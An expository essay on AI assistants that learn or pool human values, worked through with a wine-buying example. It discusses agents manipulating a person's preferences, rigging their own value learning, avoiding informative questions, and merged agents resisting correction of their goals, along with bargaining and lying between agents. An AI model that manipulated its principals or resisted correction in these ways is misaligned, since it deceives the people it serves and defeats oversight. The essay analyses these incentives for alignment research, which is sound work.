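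Judging by present tastes doesn't always stop Ann from changing them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judges by his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable and no longer wants to be a poet.

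Ann could bring her standard up to date every week and always judge by the tastes Ben has at that time. She would then buy Sauvignon once he preferred it. But if she saw the change coming, this week's Ann would have a reason to order ten weeks of Zinfandel in advance, so that next week's Ann couldn't switch. Armstrong proposes a correction that removes this reason. Suppose Ann's goal changes from u to v when Ben's tastes change. From then on she maximises

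v − E(v | the goal changes) + E(u | the goal stays the same),

which takes away what she expects to gain under the new goal and gives her what she would have expected under the old one. If she wins Ben round, she expects 100 from the corner-shop red, loses that 100 again, and receives the 50 that ten weeks of Zinfandel would have brought. After the 6 for the evening's work, she has 44, so she would rather have left him alone and had the full 50. If his tastes change without her help, she loses nothing and follows them.

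Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues its old goal fully until the change and its new goal fully afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But the agent gives no weight to what it will care about later. If Ann expected Ben to switch to Sauvignon next month, she would pour all his Sauvignon down the sink today for a slightly better glass of Zinfandel. She might not bother to keep her phone working either, since she gains nothing by hearing that his tastes have changed.

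Demski discusses another remedy, in which the agent takes whichever single action the person would approve of most, instead of planning to maximise approval over time. Ben wouldn't approve of an evening of invented reviews if Ann described it to him honestly, so she wouldn't begin. But she would depend on her model of what he approves of, which could be wrong. She would probably also achieve less than an agent that plans ahead, because some worthwhile plans have steps that look pointless on their own.

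### Leaving out one's own influence

Ann could instead aim at what Ben would have wanted without her influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write in a goal that is easy to achieve. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but this doesn't change its goal.

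For Ann, the equivalent goal is to satisfy the tastes Ben would have had that year if she had not tried to change them. He would have kept rating the corner-shop red 2, so persuading him to like it still scores 14, and she fetches the Zinfandel instead. Unlike an agent that judges by his present tastes, she can switch to sherry when he moves to Jerez, because he would have moved there anyway.

But this goal excludes her good influence along with the bad. Suppose Ann has taught Ben about wine for years, at his request, and he now loves dry whites and is grateful for it. If the goal excludes everything she did, she has to keep buying the sweet red that an untaught Ben would have liked. She also has to work out what he would have been like without her, which may be easy if she is a shop assistant, but if she has been his wife for thirty years, there is probably no answer.

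### Learning that nobody can steer

A more general approach is to state what kind of learning would leave an agent with no reason to interfere. Armstrong's example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it should value either cake or death, with a 50% probability of each. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask beforehand which is right. If it asks, it will do as it is told, which is worth 1 if the answer is cake and 3 if death, or 2 on average. The agent therefore asks, because the best it can do without asking is to cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

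Now suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be cake. Asking is then worth only 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and causes the deaths. This can happen because the agent's values depend on hearing the answer rather than on the fact it reveals. An agent that treated the answer as evidence would have settled on cake as soon as it could predict the answer.

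Armstrong's condition for avoiding this is the "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each candidate utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives that function now. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Ordinary beliefs follow the same rule. If Ann knows that Ben's call will raise her probability of Zinfandel to 77%, it should be 77% before he calls.

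Even this condition is not enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it has to choose. It will make three of whatever is easier, so its expected utility is 1.5. If it hears that the right value is the harder one, it will make only one, and its expected utility falls to 1. This news satisfies the condition because it leaves the probabilities of cake and death at 50% each, but the agent would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cake is easy". He doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he suspects that the requirement may be too strong.

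The later paper, which he wrote with Leike, Orseau and Legg, separates two properties. Learning is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the utility function it expects to end up with. Learning is uninfluenceable if the function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In the paper's main example, a child will become whatever a parent recommends. Being a banker yields a utility of 10 by a banker's standards, and being a doctor yields 1 by a doctor's.

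- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the learning is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says, the child can't expect to gain by picking one, so the learning is unriggable. But her choice of parent may still decide her career, so she does influence it.
- If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the learning is riggable. She picks her goal by picking whom to ask.

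In the riggable case, the child already knows what her mother will say. She would still ask, even if asking carried a penalty of 1 by either standard, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for the colour it plays to win. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal to having the other colour win. It is still equally likely to want a win for white or for black, so it hasn't rigged the process, but it now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve than a win.

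Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases with simple learning programs on a small grid, where each step took 0.1 off the score. A program could walk to a pile of money, a stethoscope or either parent. They compared an ordinary learner with one that always aimed at what the mother would say, whether or not it asked her. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary learner walked to her first and scored 9.5, while the other learner went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked. It took the money, expecting 4.9 from its mixture of the two goals, and scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he stood nearer. By the mother's standard it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the other learner.

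Ann's original phone call was harmless because it only revealed which kind of drinker Ben was. To keep all her learning harmless in this way, she would have to settle in advance exactly which fact she is learning about. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ben would therefore lose the power to tell Ann halfway through that she is aiming at the wrong thing, and that power is one of the main reasons to prefer a pointer.

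### Telling good influence from bad

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an assistant might use for a person whose preferences change. They assume the assistant knows all the preferences the person could have and how its actions would affect them, so none of the difficulties come from ignorance.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
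| The person at the end | It pays even more, because earlier protests count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Lock-in, or misery for the sake of a wish they have given up |
| The person as they would have been at each moment without the assistant | No credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, and some bad influence remains |
| The person at each moment, but the assistant must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
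| The person right now, looking one step ahead | Misleading headlines, and less useful help |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become, each of which must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last standard is one of their own proposals. Suppose Ben would buy his own Zinfandel if Ann did nothing. Persuading him to prefer the corner-shop red fails this standard, because the present Ben would rather be left alone. A good tutor might meet it, if neither the ignorant pupil nor the educated one would rather go without the lessons. But a convinced conspiracy theorist and his former self are unlikely to agree on anything an assistant might do about conspiracies.

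They observe that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, the assistant might teach a bored student to enjoy mathematics. She rates the early lessons at −100 and the later ones at +100, just as Bob rated the conspiracy theories, but most people would approve. A formula can't settle the matter because the numbers don't include what makes one influence acceptable and the other not.

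It may help to include what people want their own future preferences to be. Ben might be glad to acquire a taste for wine through a tasting course but not through fake reviews. Carroll and colleagues mention that their model can't yet express such preferences directly. If Ann's pointer included them, Ben himself would determine which changes in him count as legitimate. Ann would then have a reason to influence those preferences too, so the same problem would arise again with them. It still seems an improvement, since Ben probably has clearer views about being lied to than about wine.

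*Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever their designers intend. It proposes measuring that influence and limiting it to acceptable forms, rather than searching for the right snapshot of people's preferences. This is a reasonable way to supervise an assistant, but someone still has to judge which forms are acceptable.

### Is a pointer a fetish?

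There is also a moral objection to pointers, even ones that nobody could manipulate. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith considers a good person who has always meant to vote for one party and becomes convinced that it would be right to vote for the other. She will now want to vote for the other party. One explanation is that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right, and she now believes that voting for the other party is right.

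Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, how their children and friends are faring, and people getting what they deserve. Someone who cared about these things only because they fit the description "right" would have a fetish for morality. Smith compares this to the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save only one of several people from drowning and saves his wife. The man had "one thought too many" if he saved her because she is his wife and it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife.

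Ann's pointer has the same form as the desire Smith criticises, since she wants whatever fits the description "what Ben prefers". Suppose Ben is in hospital and would like company. A friend who directly cares about him visits because she doesn't want him to be lonely. Ann, who has only the pointer, visits because he prefers it, and she would be just as keen to stay away, or to smuggle in a harmful drug, if he preferred that. Ben could reasonably feel that something is missing from her motive.

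But Smith's fetishist cares about rightness, and about people only because of it. Ann cares about Ben, a particular man, and uses the description only for what he wants. She would be more like the fetishist if she wanted to please whoever her best friend happened to be. When a friend's wishes are unknown, wanting whatever he would like is ordinary consideration. Nobody thinks worse of Jerzak's shopper for wanting to bring a wine his companions will enjoy, rather than having a direct passion for one of the bottles. If Ann did care directly about Ben having Zinfandel, whether or not he liked it, she would be the friend with the fixed estimate, who keeps buying it after he has asked her to stop.

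Ann can also have both kinds of concern. The pointer would lead her to correct her mistakes about what Ben likes, and her direct concern for him would limit what she does to satisfy the pointer. Smith's objection is strongest against an Ann who has only the pointer, because she would persuade Ben to like the corner-shop red. In the ten-week example, the campaign scores 94 and the Zinfandel scores 50. If Ann assigned a disutility of more than 44 to deceiving him, she would make the drive for the Zinfandel instead.

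## Agreeing on a joint utility function when values are private

So far, Ann has given weight to Ben's utility function because she cares about him. Two agents who are indifferent to each other can also have a reason to mix their functions, as part of a deal. Each of them replaces its own goal with the same joint function,

wU + (1 − w)V,

where U is Ann's function, V is Ben's, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that settles how much each of them counts. To write this down, they need to know what U and V are. Each of them knows only one of the two, and may have a reason to lie about it.

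### What each of them gains

Suppose every month Ann can do something worth 1 to herself or something worth 3 to Ben, and Ben has the same choice in reverse. If each follows their own utility function, they get 1 each. If both adopt the joint function with w = 1/2, each does the favour and they get 3 each. Any w between 1/4 and 3/4 gives the same result. Above 3/4 Ann stops doing favours, and below 1/4 Ben stops.

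They could promise each other favours, but when Ann's turn came she would still prefer to keep the 1. Once she has adopted the joint function, she wants to do the favour, so the arrangement doesn't depend on her keeping a promise.

It matters that they adopt the same function. Suppose each of them instead counts a unit for the other as half a unit of their own. Ann then refuses a favour that would cost her 1 and give Ben 1.9, and Ben refuses the reverse, although both would be 0.9 better off if both said yes. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a general version of this. If the agents' contributions to each person's utility simply add up, and each agent can trade one person's utility against another's in small steps, then agents who maximise different weighted sums always miss some change that would help someone and harm nobody. (That the joint goal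 should be a weighted sum at all follows from a theorem of Harsanyi's.)

### Judging the deal by one's present function

It may seem odd that an agent would agree to change its goal, since the program with its utility function in a box had no reason to replace that function as long as it used the function to score every plan. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this, on the added condition that the agent foresees how a change would affect its later choices, since otherwise it is indifferent to the change. An agent that meets both conditions modifies itself only in ways that leave it acting as well as possible by its original function.

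The proof assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. A merger breaks that assumption, because Ben changes his goal only if Ann changes hers, so the proof does not rule mergers out. An agent that maximises the joint function will sometimes sacrifice U. Ann can still accept the merger while judging by U alone, because merging brings her 3 a month and refusing brings her 1.

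She has to believe that Ben will really change. If she gives that a probability of r, and gets nothing if he only pretends, she expects 3r from merging and should accept only if r is above 1/3. She is also tempted to pretend, because if Ben changes and she doesn't, she keeps her 1 and receives his 3. In online discussions about artificial agents, people have suggested that the two sides jointly build a new agent while each watches the construction, then hand over their resources to it and shut down. Humans can't do this, though a company with agreed accounts may come close.

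After a genuine merger, the result of Everitt and colleagues supports the deal, because Ann now judges by the joint function and has no wish to change back. For the same reason, she has no wish to fix a mistake in that function. Everitt and colleagues list this as one drawback of such agents, which resist correction if their function was wrong from the start.

### Reports or pointers in the contract

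Ann and Ben can write the functions they have reported into the deal, which makes the reports fixed estimates, or they can write in pointers. Suppose Ann reports her tastes correctly, and Ben honestly reports that her monthly favour should be a bottle of Sauvignon. He has mixed up two labels. The Zinfandel is worth 3 to him and the Sauvignon nothing. Compared with no deal, and measured by the functions they had before it, a year goes like this:

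| What the deal contains | Ann gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reported functions | 24 | −12 |
| Pointers, with the mistake discovered after a month | 24 | 21 |

With reported functions, Ben is the one who suffers from his own mistake. He does twelve favours and gets twelve bottles of wine he dislikes. Even so, he counts the year as a success, and neither of them corrects the mistake, because both now have a goal in which a Sauvignon for Ben is worth 3.

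The pointers need some care. If "whatever Ben prefers" means what he prefers after the merger, it refers to the joint function itself. Writing J for that function, the deal would require

J = wJ + (1 − w)J,

which is true of any function at all, so Ann and Ben would be as undetermined as the two lovers who cared only about each other. The pointers have to refer to the functions they had before they merged. Neither can alter those afterwards, although this also means that the joint agent won't follow Ben if his tastes change.

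Deliberate lies work differently from mistakes. With reported functions, a successful lie by Ben is permanent and leaves Ann worse off. With pointers, Ben gains little by lying about his tastes, because after merging he wants the actual U and V to count. He knows his report was false, so he then has a reason to admit it.

Ben can still profit by lying about whatever the deal fixes outright, such as w, the scale of his function, or how well he would do without a deal. He could also claim to be furious whenever he goes without cake, then make himself into such a person just before the merger. Ann could insist that the pointer refer to an earlier date, but then she needs good evidence of what Ben was like before he had anything to gain.

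### A lie that pays

Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose a holiday together. Each reports a utility for every option on a scale from 0 to 1, and they take the option with the highest total. These are their real values:

| | Mountains | Lake | Coast | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

If both are honest, they go to the lake. But if Ann reports 0 for the lake instead of 0.6, its total falls to 0.8 and the mountains win with 1.3. She gets 1 instead of 0.6, and Ben gets 0.3 instead of 0.8.

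If Ben anticipates Ann's lie, he can protect himself by reporting 0 for the mountains and 1 for both the lake and the coast. Her lie would then produce a three-way tie, and if they draw lots, her expected utility is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.53. She does better by reporting her true value of 0.6 for the lake, because they then go there. If Ben instead gives 1 to the coast alone, while Ann gives 1 to the mountains alone, they draw lots between those two. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Ben's is 0.65, and both would have preferred the lake.

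### Making everyone equally loud

The holiday scores use range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation instead gives each person's numbers the same spread around their average. Ann and Ben choose a probability for each option, here 1/4, and divide each function by its standard deviation. Someone who exaggerates by pushing every number to an extreme increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the numbers again.

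How far this discourages lying depends on what Ann knows. Suppose she has no idea what Ben will report, and each extra point she gives an option raises its chance of winning by about the same amount. A report's value to her is then roughly proportional to its covariance with her real utility function. This covariance is the average, over all options, of her reported utility for an option multiplied by the difference between her real utility for it and her average real utility.

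| Ann's report | Worth under range normalisation | Worth under variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0, 0 (honest) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under range normalisation, she does best by giving 1 to everything she likes more than average and 0 to the rest, which turns the procedure into approval voting. Under variance normalisation, she does best by reporting honestly, whatever her utility function is, because among reports with the same variance, the one proportional to her true utility function has the highest covariance with it.

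The protection disappears if Ann knows Ben's report. With honest reports, the variance-normalised totals are 3.11 for the mountains, 3.43 for the lake and 2.52 for the coast, so the lake wins. If Ann reports 0 for the lake, the totals become 3.07, 2.02 and 2.52, and she gets the mountains, as before.

Even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, a normalised sum can leave someone worse off than having no deal. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* considers a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. If range normalisation gives them equal weight, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. The problem can also arise between equally wealthy agents. Suppose one cares mainly about a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, while the other divides all outcomes into good and bad.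 Most decisions can move the second agent's score from 0 to 1 but barely change the first agent's, so the sum nearly always favours the second.

Treutlein gives a similar case for variance normalisation. Ann can do Ben a favour that costs her 1 and gives him 3. Ben can offer nothing in return, because his only alternative to what he does anyway would cost him 1 and Ann 3. Their utility functions have the same variance, so both get the same weight, and the sum is highest when Ann does the favour and Ben carries on as usual. This leaves Ann 1 worse off than before, so she has no reason to agree.

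Oesterheld himself suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing utilities between people, but an error in the comparison only divides the gains unevenly and doesn't leave anyone with a loss.

### Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Bargaining theory starts from the outcome if talks fail, the disagreement point d, and measures everything as a gain over it. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option x with the highest product of gains,

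(U(x) − U(d)) · (V(x) − V(d)).

If Ben doubles all his numbers, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. If he adds a constant, the constant cancels out. So this solution needs no separate normalisation. Nash proved that it is the only one that wastes no gains, doesn't depend on the choice of scale, treats people in symmetrical positions alike, and doesn't change when someone removes an option that wouldn't have been chosen. Treutlein reports that two people also reach it if they take turns making offers and the risk of a breakdown after each refusal is very small.

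The online essay with the five siblings illustrates the solution with two people who must agree on how to split a dollar or lose it. If both value money in proportion to the amount, and their scales match, every split has the same sum of utilities, so maximizing a weighted sum doesn't determine the split. The product of their utilities is highest when each gets 50 cents.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops the condition about removing options and gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In the essay's example, two dollars lie on the pavement. You can reach only one. I can pick up the other, and also yours if you leave it. So you can get at most $1 and I can get at most $2. If disagreement leaves us both with nothing, Nash gives us a dollar each, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives you 67 cents and me $1.33. The author suspects that few readers will like this. A reader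 replied that each of us can pick up a dollar without the other's agreement, so the disagreement point is really a dollar each, and both solutions leave us there.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point, which gives agents a reason to make threats. Suppose I can destroy $20 of yours at no cost to myself if we fail to agree on how to split the dollar. Nash's solution now gives me the whole dollar, because you still end up $20 better off than if we had failed to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives me about 95 cents.

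Both solutions also treat the two utility functions as known. If Ann and Ben stay at home when they can't agree, and may draw lots between destinations, this is what Ann really gets when she reports different numbers for the lake and Ben is honest:

| Ann's report for the lake | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

A moderate lie helps her under both bargaining solutions. If she understates how much she values the lake, a high chance of the mountains looks like the least she can accept. If she understates it too much, the lake drops out of consideration, and the outcome becomes a lottery between the mountains and the coast, which she values at 0. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, she then does worse than if she had been honest.

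### Myerson on bargaining with private information

A cleverer procedure might remove the incentive to lie. The economist Roger Myerson worked out what any such procedure can achieve. He started from the revelation principle, which is that procedures in which nobody gains by lying can achieve whatever other procedures can. Suppose Ann and Ben use a complicated system of offers and bluffs, and each has chosen the best strategy given the other's. A mediator could ask them for their true values and then play those strategies for them. Neither could gain by lying to the mediator, since that would only make the mediator play a strategy they had already rejected. So to find the best possible result, it is enough to search among procedures in which nobody gains by lying.

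Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that even the best of these procedures can miss worthwhile sales. Ann owns a bottle that Ben may want to buy. Each knows only their own value for it, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. No procedure can then give both of them a reason to be honest, let either refuse to take part, run without outside money, and still sell the bottle whenever Ben values it more than Ann does.

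Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If Ben's bid is at least as high as Ann's asking price, she sells him the bottle at the midpoint between the two. In one equilibrium, Ben bids two-thirds of his value plus 8⅓, and Ann asks two-thirds of hers plus 25. If the bottle is worth 60 to him and 50 to her, he bids about 48 and she asks about 58, so she keeps it even though a sale could have benefited both. They trade only when the bottle is worth at least 25 more to him than to her. Their combined gain averages 14.1, the highest possible for any procedure of this kind, compared with 16.7 if they knew each other's values.

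The theorem concerns a sale for money, whereas two merging agents compensate each other with influence, but it still gives a fair idea of the difficulty. Honesty is easy to obtain if the agents are willing to accept a worse outcome than they could have had. For example, Ann and Ben could toss a coin and let the winner choose their holiday. Neither would have any reason to lie, but Ann's expected utility would be 0.5 and Ben's 0.65, and the lake would have been better for both.

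Pointers don't avoid the problem, because Ann and Ben have to agree on the weights before anyone has looked up V. They would avoid it if they could inspect each other's minds. Artificial agents might learn to reveal their workings in a way the other side can check, provided the other side does the same.

### Merging into a procedure

A 2025 essay about coalitions of agents concludes that agents who can't verify each other's honesty should merge by adopting a shared decision procedure, leaving their utility functions unchanged. In one of its examples, two agents each want as much cake as possible. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to the agent with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same. If they toss a coin to decide which sum to adopt, the loser has a strong incentive to back out.

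The essay favors arrangements that people have little reason to cheat, such as "I cut, you choose". Ann can cut the cake into two pieces she values equally, which guarantees her half by her own measure, and Ben takes the piece he prefers. Neither has to report a utility function. Agents could also divide the kinds of decision between them, vote, or draw lots to choose who decides. The essay suggests bargaining over such procedures because nobody can foresee every decision and bargain over each outcome in advance.

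Readers objected that the cake example is unfair to weighted sums. An agent whose utility is proportional to the amount of cake would accept twice as much cake half the time. Two such agents could agree to give each cake to whoever is easier to supply at the time, and both would expect more than if they divided every cake. Another reader argued that any deal that wastes nothing must amount to a weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights.

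One reply is that these deals assume a joint agent that somebody can build and trust. In a marriage, the most efficient arrangement might be for one partner to make all the decisions and give proper weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to this, because nothing would make the partner in charge keep the bargain afterwards, so they accept some inefficiency in exchange for a say in decisions. And if an agent is a neural network with no explicit utility function, there is no function to average.

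These positions are compatible. A weighted sum is the better goal if Ann and Ben can verify each other's utility functions and the change itself. If they can't, a procedure that leaves each of them some control limits how much either can lose if the other lies, but it means losing the lake.

### Compromise without communication

Oesterheld asks whether agents could reach a similar compromise without any contact. He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D. Each person who answers C earns every other player $2, and each person who answers D earns $5 for themselves. A player always gets more by answering D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all answer C and only $5 if all answer D. The letter also says that the organisers chose the players because they think alike about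 such puzzles. Oesterheld argues that a player who answers C should therefore expect most of the others to do the same, which makes C the better choice. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

The argument relies on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, and recommends D. Oesterheld adds the hypothesis that the universe is large enough to contain many distant civilisations, some of whose members reason as we do and care about what happens elsewhere. If we give weight to their values, this is evidence that they give weight to ours, a claim Oesterheld himself calls extraordinary.

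He proposes that all these agents maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Since they can't affect each other, many of their functions will be sums of separate contributions from each region, so each agent can maximise the part that comes from its own region. This works less well for an agent that wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because the value of finding one depends on whether another agent already has.

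The agents have to choose the weights without talking, and how much they know at that point matters. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two players will each get two buttons that control a distant cake machine, and each may press only one. The first button sends some cake to the player who presses it, and the second sends 20% more to the other player. One player likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, the other has the opposite taste, and neither yet knows which flavour the machine makes. Suppose a portion is worth 2 in the preferred flavour and 1 in the other, and both flavours are equally likely.

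| What the players do | Fan of the flavour gets | Other player gets | Average beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends to the other, under weights chosen after learning the flavour | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to the fan, under equal weights chosen beforehand | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Both players prefer the last plan before they know the flavour, but one of them will regret it afterwards. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit early and stick to the weights.

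The harder problem is that each agent has to estimate the others' values. Return to the monthly favours, and suppose that Ann and Ben have never met and can't communicate. Each can give up 1 to provide something that is worth 3 to the other if it suits the other's tastes, and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability that it suits is q, each expects to gain

3q − 1

from the exchange. Both gain only if q is above 1/3.

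| Chance that the favour suits the other | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 33⅓% | 0 |
| 25% | −0.25 |

This assumes that Ben is certain to do his favour if Ann does hers. If the probability is only 80%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 3q − 1, which is positive only if q is above about 42%.

Ann's benefit depends on how well Ben guesses her tastes. Suppose Ben's tastes are common, so Ann's favour has a 90% chance of suiting him. Ann's are unusual, so his favour has only a 20% chance of suiting her. Under equal weights, Ann does her favour because Ben's expected gain of 2.7 outweighs her loss of 1. Ben doesn't do his, because her expected gain of 0.6 is less than his loss of 1. Ann therefore loses 1, while Ben gains 2.7 on average. A person whose values are hard to guess has good reason to stay out of such a compromise, even if everyone in it is sincere.

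Neither agent can ask the other what it wants, so it makes little difference here whether they have adopted pointers or average functions. It still makes some difference because they can study what distant agents probably want, and only an agent with a pointer has a reason to do so. Oesterheld suggests looking at biological and cultural evolution for clues. If such study raised q from 30% to 60% on both sides, a loss of 0.1 per exchange would become a gain of 0.8.

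Treutlein builds the uncertainty into a formal model. Every agent has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances, and assigns probabilities to the types of the others. Doubts about whether the others reason in the same way can go into the same probabilities. In one example there are two types, each of which can spend resources on its own goals or on the other type's, with diminishing returns. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, and an agent gives the other type a probability of p, the best symmetrical deal is for everyone to spend a share

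p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

on the other type. The gains then shrink quickly:

| Probability of the other type | Share spent on it | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Doubt reduces an agent's gains both because the agent is less likely to have a partner and because a partner with the same doubts spends less on the agent's goals. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly with logarithmic utility, which levels off faster.

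Treutlein prefers Nash's solution to a normalised sum as the point on which distant agents might converge, because it follows from a few plausible conditions that other agents could also find. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a flaw when several agents share the same values. If two agents with identical goals and a third with different ones divide a surplus of 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pair's goals only half, while Nash's gives them two-thirds.

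Treutlein shows that even under Nash's solution, some of the agents can sometimes do better by leaving and compromising among themselves. The agents also have no agreed disagreement point, because they haven't held any talks that could fail. And each agent is trying to predict what the others will do given its own choice, while they are trying to do the same about it. Treutlein acknowledges that such agents can't first settle their beliefs about one another and then choose, because forming those beliefs already requires making choices.

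## Acting for several people whose values are uncertain

A go-between with no interests of her own to protect is in an easier position than distant agents, who have to guess one another's values while each looks after its own. Suppose Ann is buying one bottle for Ben and Cara to share, and has no preference about which one. Ben and Cara are her principals, the people she acts for. She still needs a rule for combining what they want, and she may know one of them much better than the other.

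### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi showed in 1955 why the rule should be a weighted sum. In a common version of his theorem, Ann, Ben and Cara all have preferences over gambles that a utility function can represent, and they agree on the probabilities. Ann is indifferent between two options if both principals are. She prefers one option to another if at least one principal prefers it and neither objects. It follows that her utility function must be

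aV + bW,

where V is Ben's function, W is Cara's, and a and b are positive numbers.

The proof represents each option as a point whose coordinates are its utility to Ben and its utility to Cara. Ann is indifferent between options at the same point, so her utility depends only on the point. A gamble between two options lies on the straight line between their points, because each principal's expected utility is an average. Ann's utility for the gamble is also an average of her utilities for the two options. A function that always preserves averages in this way is linear, apart from a constant that doesn't affect preferences. Since Ann prefers any change that raises one coordinate without lowering the other, both multipliers are positive, provided the options include such changes.

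For example, suppose Ann assigns 0 to an option worth 0 to both principals, 6 to an option worth 10 to Ben and 0 to Cara, and 4 to an option worth 0 to Ben and 10 to Cara. A coin toss between the last two gives Ben and Cara an expected utility of 5 each, and Ann values it at 5. She must then value any other option worth 5 to each of them at 5 as well, which equals 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Ann meets all its conditions whether she gives Ben and Cara equal weight or gives Ben a thousand times as much weight as Cara. She has to choose the weights on some other basis, such as one of the normalisations that two bargainers might use.

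It also depends on the principals agreeing about something. Suppose Ann has a third principal, Dan, who always wants the opposite of what Ben wants. Any change that pleases Ben annoys Dan, so nearly every change has an objector. If Dan's function, −V, has weight d, the sum is aV + bW − dV, or (a − d)V + bW. By choosing a and d, Ann can give Ben's wishes any net weight, even a negative one. A group forming a coalition would presumably leave Dan out, but the theorem provides no rule for whom to include.

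The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose Ann can give a bottle to either Ben or Cara, and both count equally. A weighted sum is the same whether she gives it to Ben, gives it to Cara or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. One reply is that a full description of the outcome includes how Ann decided, so Ben's and Cara's own utility functions will already favour the toss, but this works only if they care about fair treatment.

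### The principal Ann knows less about

The theorem assumes that V and W are known. Suppose instead that, as far as Ann knows, Ben is equally likely to be a Zinfandel drinker or a Sauvignon drinker. She knows that Cara mildly prefers Sauvignon, and she gives both principals a weight of 1.

| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, if he is a Zinfandel drinker | 10 | 0 |
| Ben, if he is a Sauvignon drinker | 0 | 10 |
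| Ben's average, at 50% each | 5 | 5 |
| Cara | 0 | 2 |
| Ben's average plus Cara | 5 | 7 |

Ann buys the Sauvignon because Cara prefers it. On this scale, Ben cares five times as much as Cara does, whichever kind of drinker he is. But his two possible tastes cancel out in the average, so he has no influence on the choice until Ann learns more about him.

If Ann asks Ben, she buys either the Zinfandel, which gives a total utility of 10, or the Sauvignon, which gives 12, for an average of 11. If she doesn't ask, the expected total is 7, so his answer is worth 4. But Ben's expected utility rises from 5 to 10 while Cara's falls from 2 to 1, so Cara has a reason to keep Ann from calling him, even if she would never lie about her own tastes.

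How much influence Ben has depends on how sure Ann is about him:

| Probability that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker | Total for Zinfandel | Total for Sauvignon | Value of asking him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

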